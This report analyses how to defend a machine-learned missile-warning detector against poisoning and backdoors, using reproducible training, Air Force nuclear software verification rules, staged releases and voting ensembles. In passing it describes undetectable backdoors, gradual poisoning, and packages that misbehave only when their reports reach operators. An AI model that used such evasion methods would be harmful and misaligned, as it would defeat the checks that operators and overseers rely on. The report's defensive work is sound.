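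Two projects from 2026 extended exact repetition to much larger models. In one, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights using a library that performs every sum in a fixed order. An auditor with an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer can repeat any single step and get exactly the same result. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with optimised PyTorch. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Gensyn proposes that many auditors each check a few steps.

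Rhyner and colleagues took a different approach, which works with 4-bit numbers. The products of these numbers have so few digits that the chip can usually add them without rounding, in which case the order of addition makes no difference. Their program checks each result for possible rounding and recalculates the doubtful ones exactly. A model with 8 billion weights stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips for 200 training steps, which is far short of a complete run.

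| Work | Largest model matched exactly | Hardware | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 20–40% longer for the trainer |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8 times as long |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion, for 200 steps | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 12–60% longer with larger inputs |

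These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Large developers also use repeatable training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, is deterministic end to end.

### Why a small detector is easier to check

Training Gensyn's model took about a month on 48 GPUs. A detector that classifies short series of infrared readings would probably fit on one GPU, so its training would not need to divide sums among machines. If training normally took three hours, even running it 6.8 times slower would add less than a day to a quarterly schedule. The second party could therefore repeat the entire run instead of a sample of steps.

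It could also buy the same type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type without any special method. Shkolnikov's heart-rhythm network has 1.83 million weights and is perhaps closest to a warning detector in size and data. He used fixed formulas for the starting weights, a fixed order for the records, and only GPU operations that always add in the same order. Repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical weights, which he confirmed with MD5, an older hash function that is good enough to reveal accidental differences. A warning programme should use SHA-256, because attackers can construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash.

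However, using the same hardware and libraries makes the check less independent. If both parties train with the same corrupted copy of PyTorch, they will get the same backdoored weights and the check will pass. The second party should at least obtain its software separately. Better still, it could repeat the run on another maker's chips with one of the slower methods, which is practical for a small detector.

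If a second party repeats the training and gets exactly the same weights, this proves that the recorded data, code, seed and starting weights produce them. The check would expose a forged training record or an edit made to the weights after training. It would also expose an altered loss calculation, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, if only the first party's software contained it. It would not expose poisoned data, because both parties train on the same data. If the update began from last quarter's weights, an exact match also doesn't rule out a backdoor already in those weights, unless the second party has repeated every earlier update too.

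### What the joint government guidance recommends

The May 2025 guidance on data security closely matches the first half of the signed chain. It recommends hashing the data, signing the original version, and having each person who makes a revision sign it. A signed ledger that nobody can rewrite should record every change. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. A quarterly training schedule could usually allow for that delay.

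Some of the guidance's other advice is poorly suited to a warning detector. It suggests removing statistical outliers, which could delete data from the first launches of a new missile. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned records, which made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. According to the guidance, slow changes in a system's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack, so gradual "Boiling Frog" poisoning would be mistaken for drift.

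The supply-chain guidance of March 2026, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre first published in October 2025, recommends that organisations keep bills of materials for both software and AI, and a registry of tested and approved model versions. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its components and verify it with a checksum. The guidance does not mention that training the same model twice usually gives different weights. An operator who followed it without the methods described above could therefore mistake ordinary rounding differences for sabotage.

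Both documents leave the difficult choices to the operator. The data guidance calls filtering out malicious data "a best-effort endeavor" and prescribes no precise method. Under the supply-chain guidance, organisations should set their own priorities based on their risk assessments. Neither document sets a threshold that a detector's training data or weights would have to meet.

Some evidence suggests that signing tools are spreading. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA and Google have built the model-signing standard into their model distribution sites. This makes signatures available to many users, but it does not show how many check them or reject a model whose signature fails. NSA (2025) described the data guidance as especially relevant to the Department of Defense and to national security systems, but the owners of these systems are only "encouraged to adopt" it.

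## Nuclear weapon software rules applied to a learned detector

The American government only encourages owners of national security systems to follow its guidance on AI data, but its rules for nuclear weapon software are binding. The Air Force set out its rules in *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020), which it wrote for programs that people can read. Some of the rules would work just as well for a learned detector's weights, while others would need changes or would make no sense.

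The Air Force is also rewriting the manual. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reported that more than 80 specialists from the service, industry and other agencies met for three days to work on it. The session took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year, according to a photograph caption, the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026, the version in force was still the 2020 text with amendments from August 2022, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a replacement since.

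### What counts as weapon software

The manual puts into practice four surety standards that the Department of Defense sets for all nuclear weapons. Each standard calls for "positive measures", meaning safeguards that somebody has deliberately put in place. They have to:

1. stop a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear explosion;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except in carrying out war orders or at the direction of a competent authority;
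3. prevent accidental arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. keep weapons adequately secure.

These standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to Deborah Rosenblum, the official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) then reworded the fourth standard, which now calls for preventing unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon. The new wording takes effect only after the armed services have revised their own rules, and DAFMAN 91-119 still has the old wording.

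None of the four standards concerns whether a warning is true. If a president ordered a launch in response to a false warning, the launch would satisfy the second standard because a competent authority had directed it.

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. (Prearming is a reversible first step towards use.) It also covers certain test equipment and storage-site controls, and programs that exchange data with any of this software. The manual does not list warning software.

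A warning detector would fall outside the definition of nuclear critical software, even if it had a backdoor. Nuclear critical software is software that can start or alter a critical signal, or block a command to make a weapon safe. The Air Force defines a critical signal as an action or message that helps to ready a weapon for use or to make it safe again. The signal begins with human intent, meaning an authorised person's decision to act, and ends at the weapon. A detector acts before the signal begins, by influencing what the president intends, and it cannot alter a launch order.

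Other Air Force documents have roughly the same scope. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive from January, defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, a means of delivering it and the specialised support for both. The department's companion manual on hardware (Department of the Air Force, 2023) limits safety certification to weapon system designs that affect surety. On a plain reading, neither document covers a warning satellite.

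Other rules presumably cover warning software. The 2024 instruction and the Department of Defense manual that implements the surety standards both refer readers to a separate directive, S-5210.81, for the safety and security of nuclear command and control. The "S" marks the directive as secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers warning software or what it requires. The department's chief information officer also sets technology and supply-chain standards, but for the whole department rather than specifically for nuclear warning.

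### How cross-check analysis works

The Air Force's safety office decides how much verification each piece of weapon software needs. If an update doesn't change the nuclear critical code, the developer may only have to repeat its own tests (regression testing). For more sensitive parts, such as software that passes along targeting data, an outside team does a technical evaluation to confirm that it meets the safety rules.

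Cross-check analysis is the most demanding form of verification. It applies to software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal, and to anything that shares memory with such software. The outside team assumes faults are accidental in a technical evaluation, but in a cross-check analysis it also looks for sabotage and protects its own work from saboteurs.

The analysis starts with choosing verifiers, who must be independent of the developer in management, money and technical work. The verifiers and developer cannot belong to the same company, and if both are government organisations, they may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and write their own tests for sabotage and unintended actions. They may look at the developer's sabotage tests only after finishing their own, presumably so that they don't repeat the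 developer's oversights.

The verifiers then get their own copies of the compilers and other tools, from the original suppliers wherever possible. They examine the source code and run the software on the same kind of hardware it will use in service, or on a proven simulation of that hardware. Finally, they rebuild the program from source and compare the result with the developer's version bit for bit.

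The verifiers keep their methods and test plans from the developer throughout. Even a report of a fault should not reveal which test found it. If a fault looks like sabotage, the verifiers report it directly to the safety office, so the developer's managers cannot suppress it.

A developer must wait three years, or the length of the last release cycle if that is longer, before hiring a former verifier for the same software program. A verifier who hoped for a job with the developer might be lenient, and one who moved there could tell new colleagues what the tests check. With quarterly updates, the three-year minimum would cover 12 releases. The verifiers could replace most of their secret test records in that time, so a former colleague's knowledge would be out of date.

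This restriction applies only to people who leave the verifiers to join the developer. Someone who moves from the developer to the verifiers could end up checking a detector they had helped to train, even after later updates, because each quarter's weights may build on the last. A warning programme should probably restrict both moves.

### The rules one by one

In its manual, the Department of the Air Force counts data files, configuration files and external parameters as software when they affect how a weapon operates. If that rule applied to a learned detector, an update that changed only the weights or the threshold would still need review. The manual does not mention machine learning, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from its wording.

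| Rule for weapon software | Would it work for learned weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every file before running, and assume failure until the check succeeds | Yes | A hash covers weights and settings as well as code |
| Protect software in transit | Yes | Encryption and signatures work on any file |
| Detect and correct memory errors | Yes | Stored weights are as exposed to flipped bits as code |
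| Keep the verifiers' tests secret | Yes | Engineers can train a detector to pass any test they know |
| Use verifiers from another organisation | Yes | The verifiers would also need their own labelled records |
| Buy build tools anonymously | Partly | Tools are for sale to anyone, but classified training data is not |
| Rebuild the software and compare every bit | Only with repeatable training | Ordinary retraining produces slightly different weights |
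| Use source code that a verifier can read | No | Reading a list of weights does not show what the detector will do |
| Remove unused code | No | A backdoor has no separate code to remove |
| Ban software that modifies itself | Yes | Engineers can do all the training before release |
| Ban continuous delivery of critical software | Yes, at a cost | Each update has to wait for the verifiers |
| Accept no input from continuously delivered software | With difficulty | The ground system that supplies the data also keeps changing |
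| Return to a safe state after a fault | No | Neither silence nor an alarm is safe |

Some of the loading and transport rules are stricter than ordinary practice. When developers copy software to a write-once disk, they must use a different program from the one that wrote the disk to compare the copy with the original. Otherwise, a corrupted disk-writing program could alter the detector's weights and then report a perfect copy.

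The memory rule requires hardware that corrects any single flipped bit in a block of memory and detects any two. This would help against the Rowhammer attacks described earlier, because an attacker would have to flip at least three bits in the same small block to have a chance of going unnoticed.

Buying anonymously, which the Air Force calls a "blind buy", stops a supplier from sabotaging only the copy it sells to a weapon programme. The supplier would have to sabotage every customer's copy, and another customer might notice. The rule would be less effective for training software, because other customers would not notice a fault that appeared only in training on infrared readings of missiles.

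The manual advises developers to use mature compilers from reputable suppliers but does not require the compilers to be certified. This is a reasonable compromise when verifiers can read the source code and compare it with the finished program. A training library would presumably count as the same kind of tool, but it has more influence than a compiler because the weights come entirely from the library, the training code and the data. A warning programme would need to check the library much more carefully than a compiler.

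Keeping tests secret from the developer makes them reliable only if the developer cannot resubmit repeatedly. As calculated earlier, a detector that catches 69 per cent of a new missile's launches has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 8 in a test. If the developer submitted ten such detectors, trained separately, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass. The safety office can already reject releases with known faults, and a warning programme could also limit how often a developer may resubmit.

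Faults are also harder to report in a learned detector. Verifiers who find an error in ordinary code can point to the faulty line without describing the test. With a learned detector, they can only point to the launches it missed, because the weights have no faulty line to identify. Sharing those launches reveals part of the secret test, and the developer may train the next version on it. But without them, the developer may be unable to fix the fault. The verifiers could instead name the missile type and replace its test records, but a new missile may have no spare records.

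### Source code that nobody can read

Verifiers of weapon software have to examine its source code and cannot rely on documents and design models alone. All the code should be "intelligible and easily audited", including code that another program has generated. Training also generates a detector's weights automatically, but they are not intelligible in this sense.

Verifiers can read a learned detector's training program and training data, but this does not give them the fair idea of its behavior that they would get from reading a normal program. A verifier who has checked all 1,002,000 records in the earlier example still does not know how the detector will classify the next plume. This weakens the argument, which a developer could make, that the training program and data are the real source code and the weights are only the compiled result.

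The developer could also request a deviation, the Air Force's term for permission not to meet a rule. A deviation would document the unmet requirement but not resolve it. Before granting one, the safety office would probably want other evidence, such as scans for backdoors and comparisons with a separately trained detector.

A third option is to use a detector that people can read. A decision tree classifies a record through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the source is climbing. If classifying a record never takes more than five questions, the whole tree contains at most 31, and a verifier could study every one. Such a detector might well miss more launches than a neural network, and the developer would have to measure how many.

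The ban on unused code fails less obviously. Code that never runs in tests is suspicious because it may run only when a trigger appears. The Air Force prefers to check for such code by running the tests and recording which statements the computer executes. But in a typical small neural network, the computer performs nearly the same series of calculations for every input, so a single input could exercise almost all the code. The detector would therefore pass this check whether or not it had a backdoor.

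Cross-check verifiers also have to show that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else". Ordinary tests of a detector cannot establish this, because they are very unlikely to include a trigger. An honest verifier could report finding no sabotage, but could not certify that the weights contained none.

### Rules on change

Nuclear weapon software may not modify its own instructions or those of another program. Strictly speaking, a detector that adjusted its weights in service would change its data, not its instructions. But the Department of the Air Force also requires developers to make constants read-only in memory, and it allows only certified versions into service. Together, these rules would prohibit a warning detector from learning in the field, a capability Lockheed Martin proposes for its interceptor. They would still allow quarterly retraining in a laboratory.

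Continuous delivery means releasing software in frequent small steps, with automated tests replacing most formal approval. The Air Force bans it for nuclear critical software because it would bypass the independent verifiers. The method depends on the developer's own tests being good enough, and the Air Force considers that assumption contrary to Defense Department policy on nuclear weapons.

Quarterly updates would be permissible if outside verifiers approved each one, but approval might take a long time. Suppose each cross-check analysis took six months. If a missile were first tested just after one quarter's data cutoff, the next retraining would come three months later, and approval would take another six. The detector in service would have no training on that missile for about nine months. Because a new version would arrive every three months, the programme would also need two teams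 of verifiers working in parallel.

Nuclear critical software may not process input from continuously delivered software either. A learned detector gets its readings through a ground system such as FORGE, which the Space Force is still developing while using it. If the rule applied to the detector, the Space Force would have to slow updates to the parts of FORGE that process the readings, or place the detector so that it receives the readings before those parts do.

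Under the manual, a component that only relays a critical signal does not count as altering it if the component cannot interpret the message and the receiver can verify the message's origin and integrity. By the same reasoning, if the ground station signed each reading, the Space Force could change the relays between the station and the detector as often as it liked. Software that subtracted the background or rescaled the readings would still need certification, because it would change what the detector received.

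The input rule would also bar a warning detector that its operators update by continuous delivery from sending its reports directly to launch software. The manual therefore already places a welcome restriction on one way of automating a launch, although the Air Force did not write it with warning systems in mind.

Two provisions on frequent updates would be worth copying. Developers who use continuous delivery for other parts of a weapon system have to run the full set of safety tests automatically on every release. If the tests take too long, they should add people or computers rather than change the tests. The safety office can also order a new cross-check of unchanged critical software when many small changes have accumulated around it. A similar review of a detector might reveal gradual poisoning that had passed every quarterly check.

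Under the nuclear weapon software rules, a change to certain test equipment does not need a technical evaluation if the developer changes only the constants that set the pass limits. Copying this exemption for learned detectors would be dangerous, because a detector's threshold is also a constant, and raising it can make the detector miss launches.

### A warning system has no safe state

A nuclear weapon is in a safe state when even the final launch or release command would not cause a nuclear explosion. Much of the manual concerns how to return to that state. If weapon software detects a serious fault or an unauthorised change to its code, it must stop all critical signals and make the weapon safe. The Air Force suggests a small separate device that monitors a regular message from the main processor and deactivates the weapon's critical functions if the message stops.

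This approach works because one of the two possible errors is always tolerable. If an arming command fails to arrive, the weapon stays safe, and the Department of the Air Force treats the failure as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. For a command that makes the weapon safe, the tolerable error is sending it unnecessarily.

| Message | If it fails to arrive | If software sends it wrongly |
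|---|---|---|
| Arm the weapon | The weapon stays safe | Someone could detonate it without authority |
| Make the weapon safe | The weapon may stay armed against orders | The weapon is unavailable for a time |
| Report a missile launch | The country may not know that it is under attack | Leaders may respond to an attack that is not happening |

A launch report has no tolerable error, whether a faulty detector falls silent or raises an alarm.

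A simple formula shows the difference. Let p be the probability that a launch is real, F the harm from a false warning, and M the harm from a missed attack. Reporting the launch does less expected harm than staying silent when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed attack were equally harmful, the detector should report any launch that was more likely real than not. If a missed attack were nine times as harmful, it should report any launch with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. For an arming command, a wrongly sent signal is so much more harmful than a missing one that the threshold is close to 100 per cent, and the software should do nothing if there is any doubt. For a launch report, both harms are enormous and nobody can measure them. Engineers therefore cannot calculate a safe default, and somebody with political authority has to choose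 how to balance the two harms.

A detector can still respond to a fault by reporting that it is out of service, but operators must be able to distinguish this from a report of no launches. They would then know to rely on other satellites and the radars, or on the radars alone if all the satellites depended on the same detector. A weapon that shuts itself down when it finds an altered file remains safe, but if a detector did the same, an intruder could disable it by altering a file just before an attack.

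The Air Force does not treat the speed at which weapon software processes an arming or launch command as a safety concern, but a warning that arrives several minutes late can be as bad as no warning.

Surety also covers a weapon's failure to work when its use is authorised. The Air Force's January 2026 directive includes preventing "degradation of weapon effectiveness" in its definition of surety. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved in August, requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as against unauthorised use. Weapon designers therefore already have to balance two kinds of failure, but they can treat the two separately, for example by keeping a weapon locked until a command to use it arrives and then making sure that the command can unlock it. A detector can't separate them this way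 because it has no command to wait for and must itself decide whether anything has happened.

The rules for the command that makes a weapon safe are probably the best model for a launch report. That command has priority over all other messages, and the software that handles it must not pause the processor or run in an unpredictable order. The software has to attempt the command even if the weapon is about to lose power. These rules would help a genuine launch report get through, but they would not prevent a false one.

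### Whether to certify warning software

The Pentagon's reasons for updating its surety standards could help support extending surety certification to warning. The Department of Defense says digital technology can make information processing and decisions more reliable but may also introduce new vulnerabilities into nuclear systems. The Department of the Air Force adds that aviation regulators in America and Europe and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also require independent verification. These statements concern weapons, aircraft and power plants, so applying them to warning is an inference. It seems fair because a learned detector's developers choose most of the records they test it on, and an outside team testing it on secret records would remove that advantage.

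Certification might also prevent ordinary accidents. The false alarm of November 1979 followed software tests on NORAD's live warning computers. A rule that allowed only certified software into service would have forbidden those tests.

The main argument against certification is the delay it causes. The Space Force expects to keep changing its ground software indefinitely, as Groller's remark about never being done suggests. A nine-month wait for approval would help an adversary that wanted to keep the detector out of date.

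Colonel Andrew Lazar, who heads the Air Force's weapons safety division, told Segura that his team aimed to help weapon-system programmes meet the standards "without slowing you down". Segura gives no figures for how long certification takes now or how much time the rewrite would save.

The other objection is cost. Following the manual literally would require new computers and new code as well as the extra verifiers. Developers may not use general-purpose computers in components that can alter a critical signal, and the manual recommends only three programming languages (Ada, C and C++) for new software. FORGE comes in software containers, which normally run on general-purpose servers. The Space Force would therefore have to rebuild much more than the detector. Spending that money on another satellite or radar instead might reduce the risk of a missed attack by more.

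Certification could also give operators too much confidence. An independent team has to read the code of ordinary weapon software before it is certified. Certification of a learned detector would have to rest on weaker evidence, but the officers who received the detector's reports might not know that.

The Space Force could adopt only the parts of the manual that work. Secret tests, outside verifiers, protected transport and verified loading would add little delay if the test team already had to approve each quarterly update. The Space Force could require a full cross-check once a year, and whenever the developer changed the network's structure or the training code. This would be weaker than the Air Force's requirements for a weapon, since up to three updates a year would enter service after a lighter review.

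The manual's rules for navigation software suggest where to concentrate the effort. This software normally needs a technical evaluation. A programme can skip the evaluation if the weapon combines at least two independent navigation sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and an inertial system, which tracks position by measuring acceleration and rotation. But the software that merges the sources would most likely need a full cross-check.

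Missile warning already draws on two sources, infrared satellites and radars. The Space Force could therefore reserve the strictest verification for the program that combines their reports. Engineers could write that program by hand, verifiers could read it, and it would not have to change every time a new missile appeared. This arrangement would mainly protect against false warnings. It would depend on the two sources being independent, which they would not be if one contractor trained learned detectors for both using the same library and the same list of launches.

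## Limiting the damage from one bad update

Even the strictest verification cannot rule out a backdoor in a set of weights, so operators of a warning detector should plan for a compromised update that passes every check. They can limit how much authority a new version has at first, how many sensors depend on it, and how long it takes to replace.

### Frozen weights and parallel running

Freezing a detector means keeping its weights exactly the same between approved releases. Any difference between the weights in memory and the approved file is then a sign of tampering or a hardware fault. Freezing also prevents a foreign state from shifting the detector between releases by staging events. But it preserves any backdoor already in the approved file. This may help the adversary, because further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

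In parallel running, the new version receives the same live readings as the old one, but its reports go to a log instead of the operators. This should reveal crashes, a threshold meant for another satellite, or a sudden rise in false reports. It may also expose a crude attempt to hide one type of missile. In the quarterly example, a month of live data would include about 13 launches of the new missile. A version that missed half of these launches would have about a one in 8,000 chance of catching all 13. Engineers would need radar tracks or other intelligence to know about any launches that both versions missed.

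Running the versions side by side does not reveal a backdoor unless its trigger appears, and a longer run may not help. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to backdoor certain networks so that their inputs and outputs do not differ statistically from those of a clean network.

A malicious package could also include code that checks whether its reports are reaching the operators and misbehaves only if they are. Engineers can make that check harder by giving both versions identical inputs and using a small, separate program to select which version's reports are sent to the operators.

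### Releasing to one sensor first

In a staged release, the new version first runs on one satellite's data or at one ground site. An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, shows the danger of skipping this step. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score every web request so that its customers can block bots. The model reads a file listing the traits it should consider.

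On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of this file, which then spread to every machine in the network. The larger file exceeded the software's size limit and caused it to fail, according to a statement by Cloudflare's chief executive quoted in Willison (2025). Cloudflare (2025) reported that the disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes. If the file had gone to a few machines first, engineers would probably have seen them fail and stopped the release.

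A backdoor causes no such failure. The adversary only has to wait until the new version is processing every satellite's data.

Operators can lengthen that wait by never running one version everywhere. Suppose they divide the satellites into four groups and give each new version to the first group immediately, then to the others after three, six and nine months. A new backdoor would affect only one group for the first three months. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed hidden for almost nine months, so this schedule would leave barely enough time to discover a similar one before it reached the last group. The last group would also wait nine extra months for a version trained on a new missile.

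Separating test and live systems prevents simulated data or an unapproved version of the detector from reaching operators, as simulated data did in November 1979. It also makes the live detector harder to change for an intruder on the test network. But it does not stop a backdoored version that has passed its tests, because staff will install that version on the live system themselves.

Restoring an earlier version is the quickest remedy for a fault that somebody has noticed. Converge Digest reported that Cloudflare resolved the main problem in November by restoring an earlier file across its network. Cloudflare has since adopted a "fail stale" policy of using the last configuration known to work wherever possible. Operators of a warning detector could do the same by keeping the previous version loaded. Rollback protection would normally block an older version number, so the approvers would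 have to re-sign the old weights under a new number in advance.

If an update contains a backdoor that hides launches, operators would have no reason to restore the old version until an attack has begun. They would then have only minutes to decide whether to trust the radars or the satellite detector, which would be reporting no launches. If the previous version were still running in parallel, they could check its reports immediately.

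### Voting over partitions of the data

Several models can vote on each reading, so that a few poisoned records cannot decide the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a form of voting with a mathematical guarantee. The training program divides the records into separate groups, called partitions, using a rule that depends only on each record's contents, and trains one model on each partition. All the models then classify a new reading, and the class with the most votes wins.

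Each record belongs to only one partition, so adding or removing a record can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The result cannot change if the adversary adds or removes no more than

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

records, where the brackets mean rounding down. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. With 100 partitions and a vote of 80 to 20, the result withstands 30 such changes, or 29 if ties go against it.

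Editing a record counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, which may affect two partitions, so the guarantee covers only 15 edited records, or 14 if ties go against the winner. Engineers could restore the higher figures by assigning records to partitions by a serial number that the adversary cannot alter, so that an edited record stays in its original partition.

The main drawback of partition voting is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested their method on German traffic signs, with 43 kinds of sign and about 1,000 images of each. The vote was right for 89.2 per cent of clean test images with 50 partitions, but for only 55.9 per cent with 100.

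The drawback would be greater for a rare missile. If the rule spreads 40 launches of a new missile randomly over 100 partitions, each partition has a 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, chance of getting none, so about 67 of the models would have no example of the missile. Unless the missile resembled an older one, those models would probably classify it as harmless and outvote the other 33. The guarantee would then apply to the wrong answer, and adding even 16 more correctly labelled launches could not reverse it.

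Levine and Feizi also offer a variant that protects only against false labels. Every model learns from all the readings without their labels, then from the labels in its own partition. With 400 partitions, this variant classified 95.8 per cent of the traffic signs correctly, and at least half the test images were guaranteed a correct answer even if 176 labels were flipped. This variant loses much less accuracy, but with only 40 launches, most partitions would still have no labelled example of the new missile.

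### Newer guarantees

Using ten partitions instead of 100 would give each model about four launches of the new missile, and each partition would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting none. But under the original formula, a vote among ten models can withstand at most five changes. The formula assumes one bad record is enough to change a model's vote, though in practice it may take many.

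In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many flipped labels each model could withstand. On a standard set of small photographs, one of their methods gave a median guarantee of 219 flips with 10 partitions but only 173 with 1,000. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than any voting ensemble. This is encouraging for detecting rare missiles, because a single model can learn from all 40 launches. However, the method covers only flipped labels, and its exact results hold only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate.

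Some other improvements are less useful for missile warning. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, added a second round of voting between the two leading classes and improved certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 per cent. A detector that chooses only between launch and no launch would gain nothing, because the second round would repeat the first.

Backdoors are harder to guarantee against because the adversary changes both the training data and the live reading. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partition voting with random noise added to the live reading to guarantee robustness against limited changes to the training data and the live reading. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the defender set separate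 limits on how many training records are altered and on how much their readings, their labels and the live reading change. Its guarantee does not cover inserted or deleted records. Both methods require a limit on how far the trigger changes the live reading, and an adversary that can alter a missile's plume may exceed it.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to linked records, as long as altering one record affects only one partition. Warning data could easily break that condition. For example, if a single calibration file corrects every reading, one change to it affects all the partitions.

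Having so few launches may also limit what any method can achieve. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if accurate learning requires at least n clean records, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a set of N. They proved this for several simplified problems but not in general. If a detector needs 10 launches to learn a new missile and the archive contains 40, it could tolerate perhaps four bad records. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the conjecture omits a constant factor. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to cause errors of every kind. This objection does not apply to hiding one missile, which is a targeted attack.

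### Voting over successive versions

Partition voting gives no protection if the adversary alters the training code or the finished package, because every model in the vote may then be compromised. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead add one new model with each update, leave the older models unchanged, and have the most recent models vote.

Wang and Feizi designed this method for poisoned data, but it should also limit the effect of a backdoored package. The package would control only one vote, provided that the program counting the votes was separate from it. If three quarterly versions voted, one backdoored version could not hide a launch that the other two recognised.

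The drawback is that a new missile also needs two votes. At first only the newest version has trained on it, so the vote would delay recognition by three months. With 12 versions, a majority vote would survive five bad updates, but a new missile would need seven votes. The seventh would come a year and a half after the first version learned to recognise the missile.

Operators could instead let any one of the three versions trigger a report. Two bad versions could not then hide a launch that the third recognised, and the system would report a new missile even if only one version recognised it. However, one bad version could generate false warnings by itself. Even without an attack, false reports could rise from 1,000 to as many as 3,000 per quarter if the versions made different mistakes.

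Having several versions of a model vote works best against an adversary with brief access. Wang and Feizi tested monthly updates on about 192,000 news headlines, with up to 24 models voting. For many headlines, the result was provably safe from attacks that had started no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. The proof holds only if the adversary cannot backdate records, so a warning archive would need signed timestamps.

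The damage also depends on how much training data successive versions share. If each version trains on the latest four quarters of records, one quarter of poisoned data can affect four versions in a row. If each trains on the whole archive, every later version may learn the same error. Training on one quarter at a time avoids this overlap but leaves each model with few examples of rare missiles. A backdoor can also pass from one version to the next if each starts from the previous version's weights.

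### What satellite and radar detectors may share

Dual phenomenology gives operators a second source of warning, radar, which a compromised satellite detector cannot change if the radars use separate software. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellite and radar systems each use a learned detector with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If these risks are independent, the chance that both detectors are compromised is 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000.

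Now suppose that both detectors use the same library, and that there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a compromise in it that disables both. If p is each detector's own risk and s is the shared risk, the chance that both fail is

s + (1 − s)p²

With these numbers, the total risk is about 0.51 per cent, roughly 50 times the earlier figure. Reducing each detector's own risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent would only lower the total to about 0.5 per cent, while halving the shared risk would nearly halve it.

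A corrupted library might not disable both detectors, because infrared and radar data look very different and an adversary might struggle to produce a trigger that worked in both. But the library could contain code that stopped both programs on a certain date, without any trigger in the sensor data.

| What the detectors share | How one fault could affect both | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
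| Training library or compiler | The same altered code produces both detectors | Use different libraries and compilers |
| Parts supplier | Both sensors contain chips with the same hidden fault | Buy different designs from different makers |
| Labels | Both detectors learn from the same false list of launches | Have two teams compile separate lists |
| Staff | One administrator or approver can change both | Give each detector its own staff and accounts |
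| Release date | Both detectors change at once, so neither is a stable comparison | Update them in different months |

Labels are the hardest thing to keep separate between the satellite and radar detectors. Radar tracks are among the best evidence for checking the labels on satellite records, but this check makes the two systems less independent. If the radar detector misses a launch, analysts may label the satellite's recording of it as harmless, and the satellite detector will learn the same mistake. Analysts should therefore examine each disagreement between the two sensors instead of always accepting the radar result.

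Complete separation would probably require two contractors with separate supply chains, which would be expensive. Keeping hand-written rules in the radar software might be cheaper, since those rules would not depend on a training library or labelled examples.

### The cost of not updating

Stopping updates also carries risk, because drift continues while a detector stays the same, and its effect can vary greatly between classes. In Wang and Feizi's study of news headlines, a model trained on only the latest month classified 59 per cent of world news correctly, but one trained on the latest 12 months classified only about 26 per cent correctly. For travel stories, the longer period raised accuracy from 52 to 62 per cent. News changes much faster than rocket motors, so these figures do not show how quickly a missile detector would lose accuracy, but they suggest that operators should measure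 drift separately for each missile type.

Unpatched software is a separate problem because more attackers know how to exploit a library flaw after it becomes public. Operators can usually install the fix without retraining the detector. But a new library version may change how the computer rounds numbers, so they should run the patched detector on stored readings and compare its scores with the old ones.

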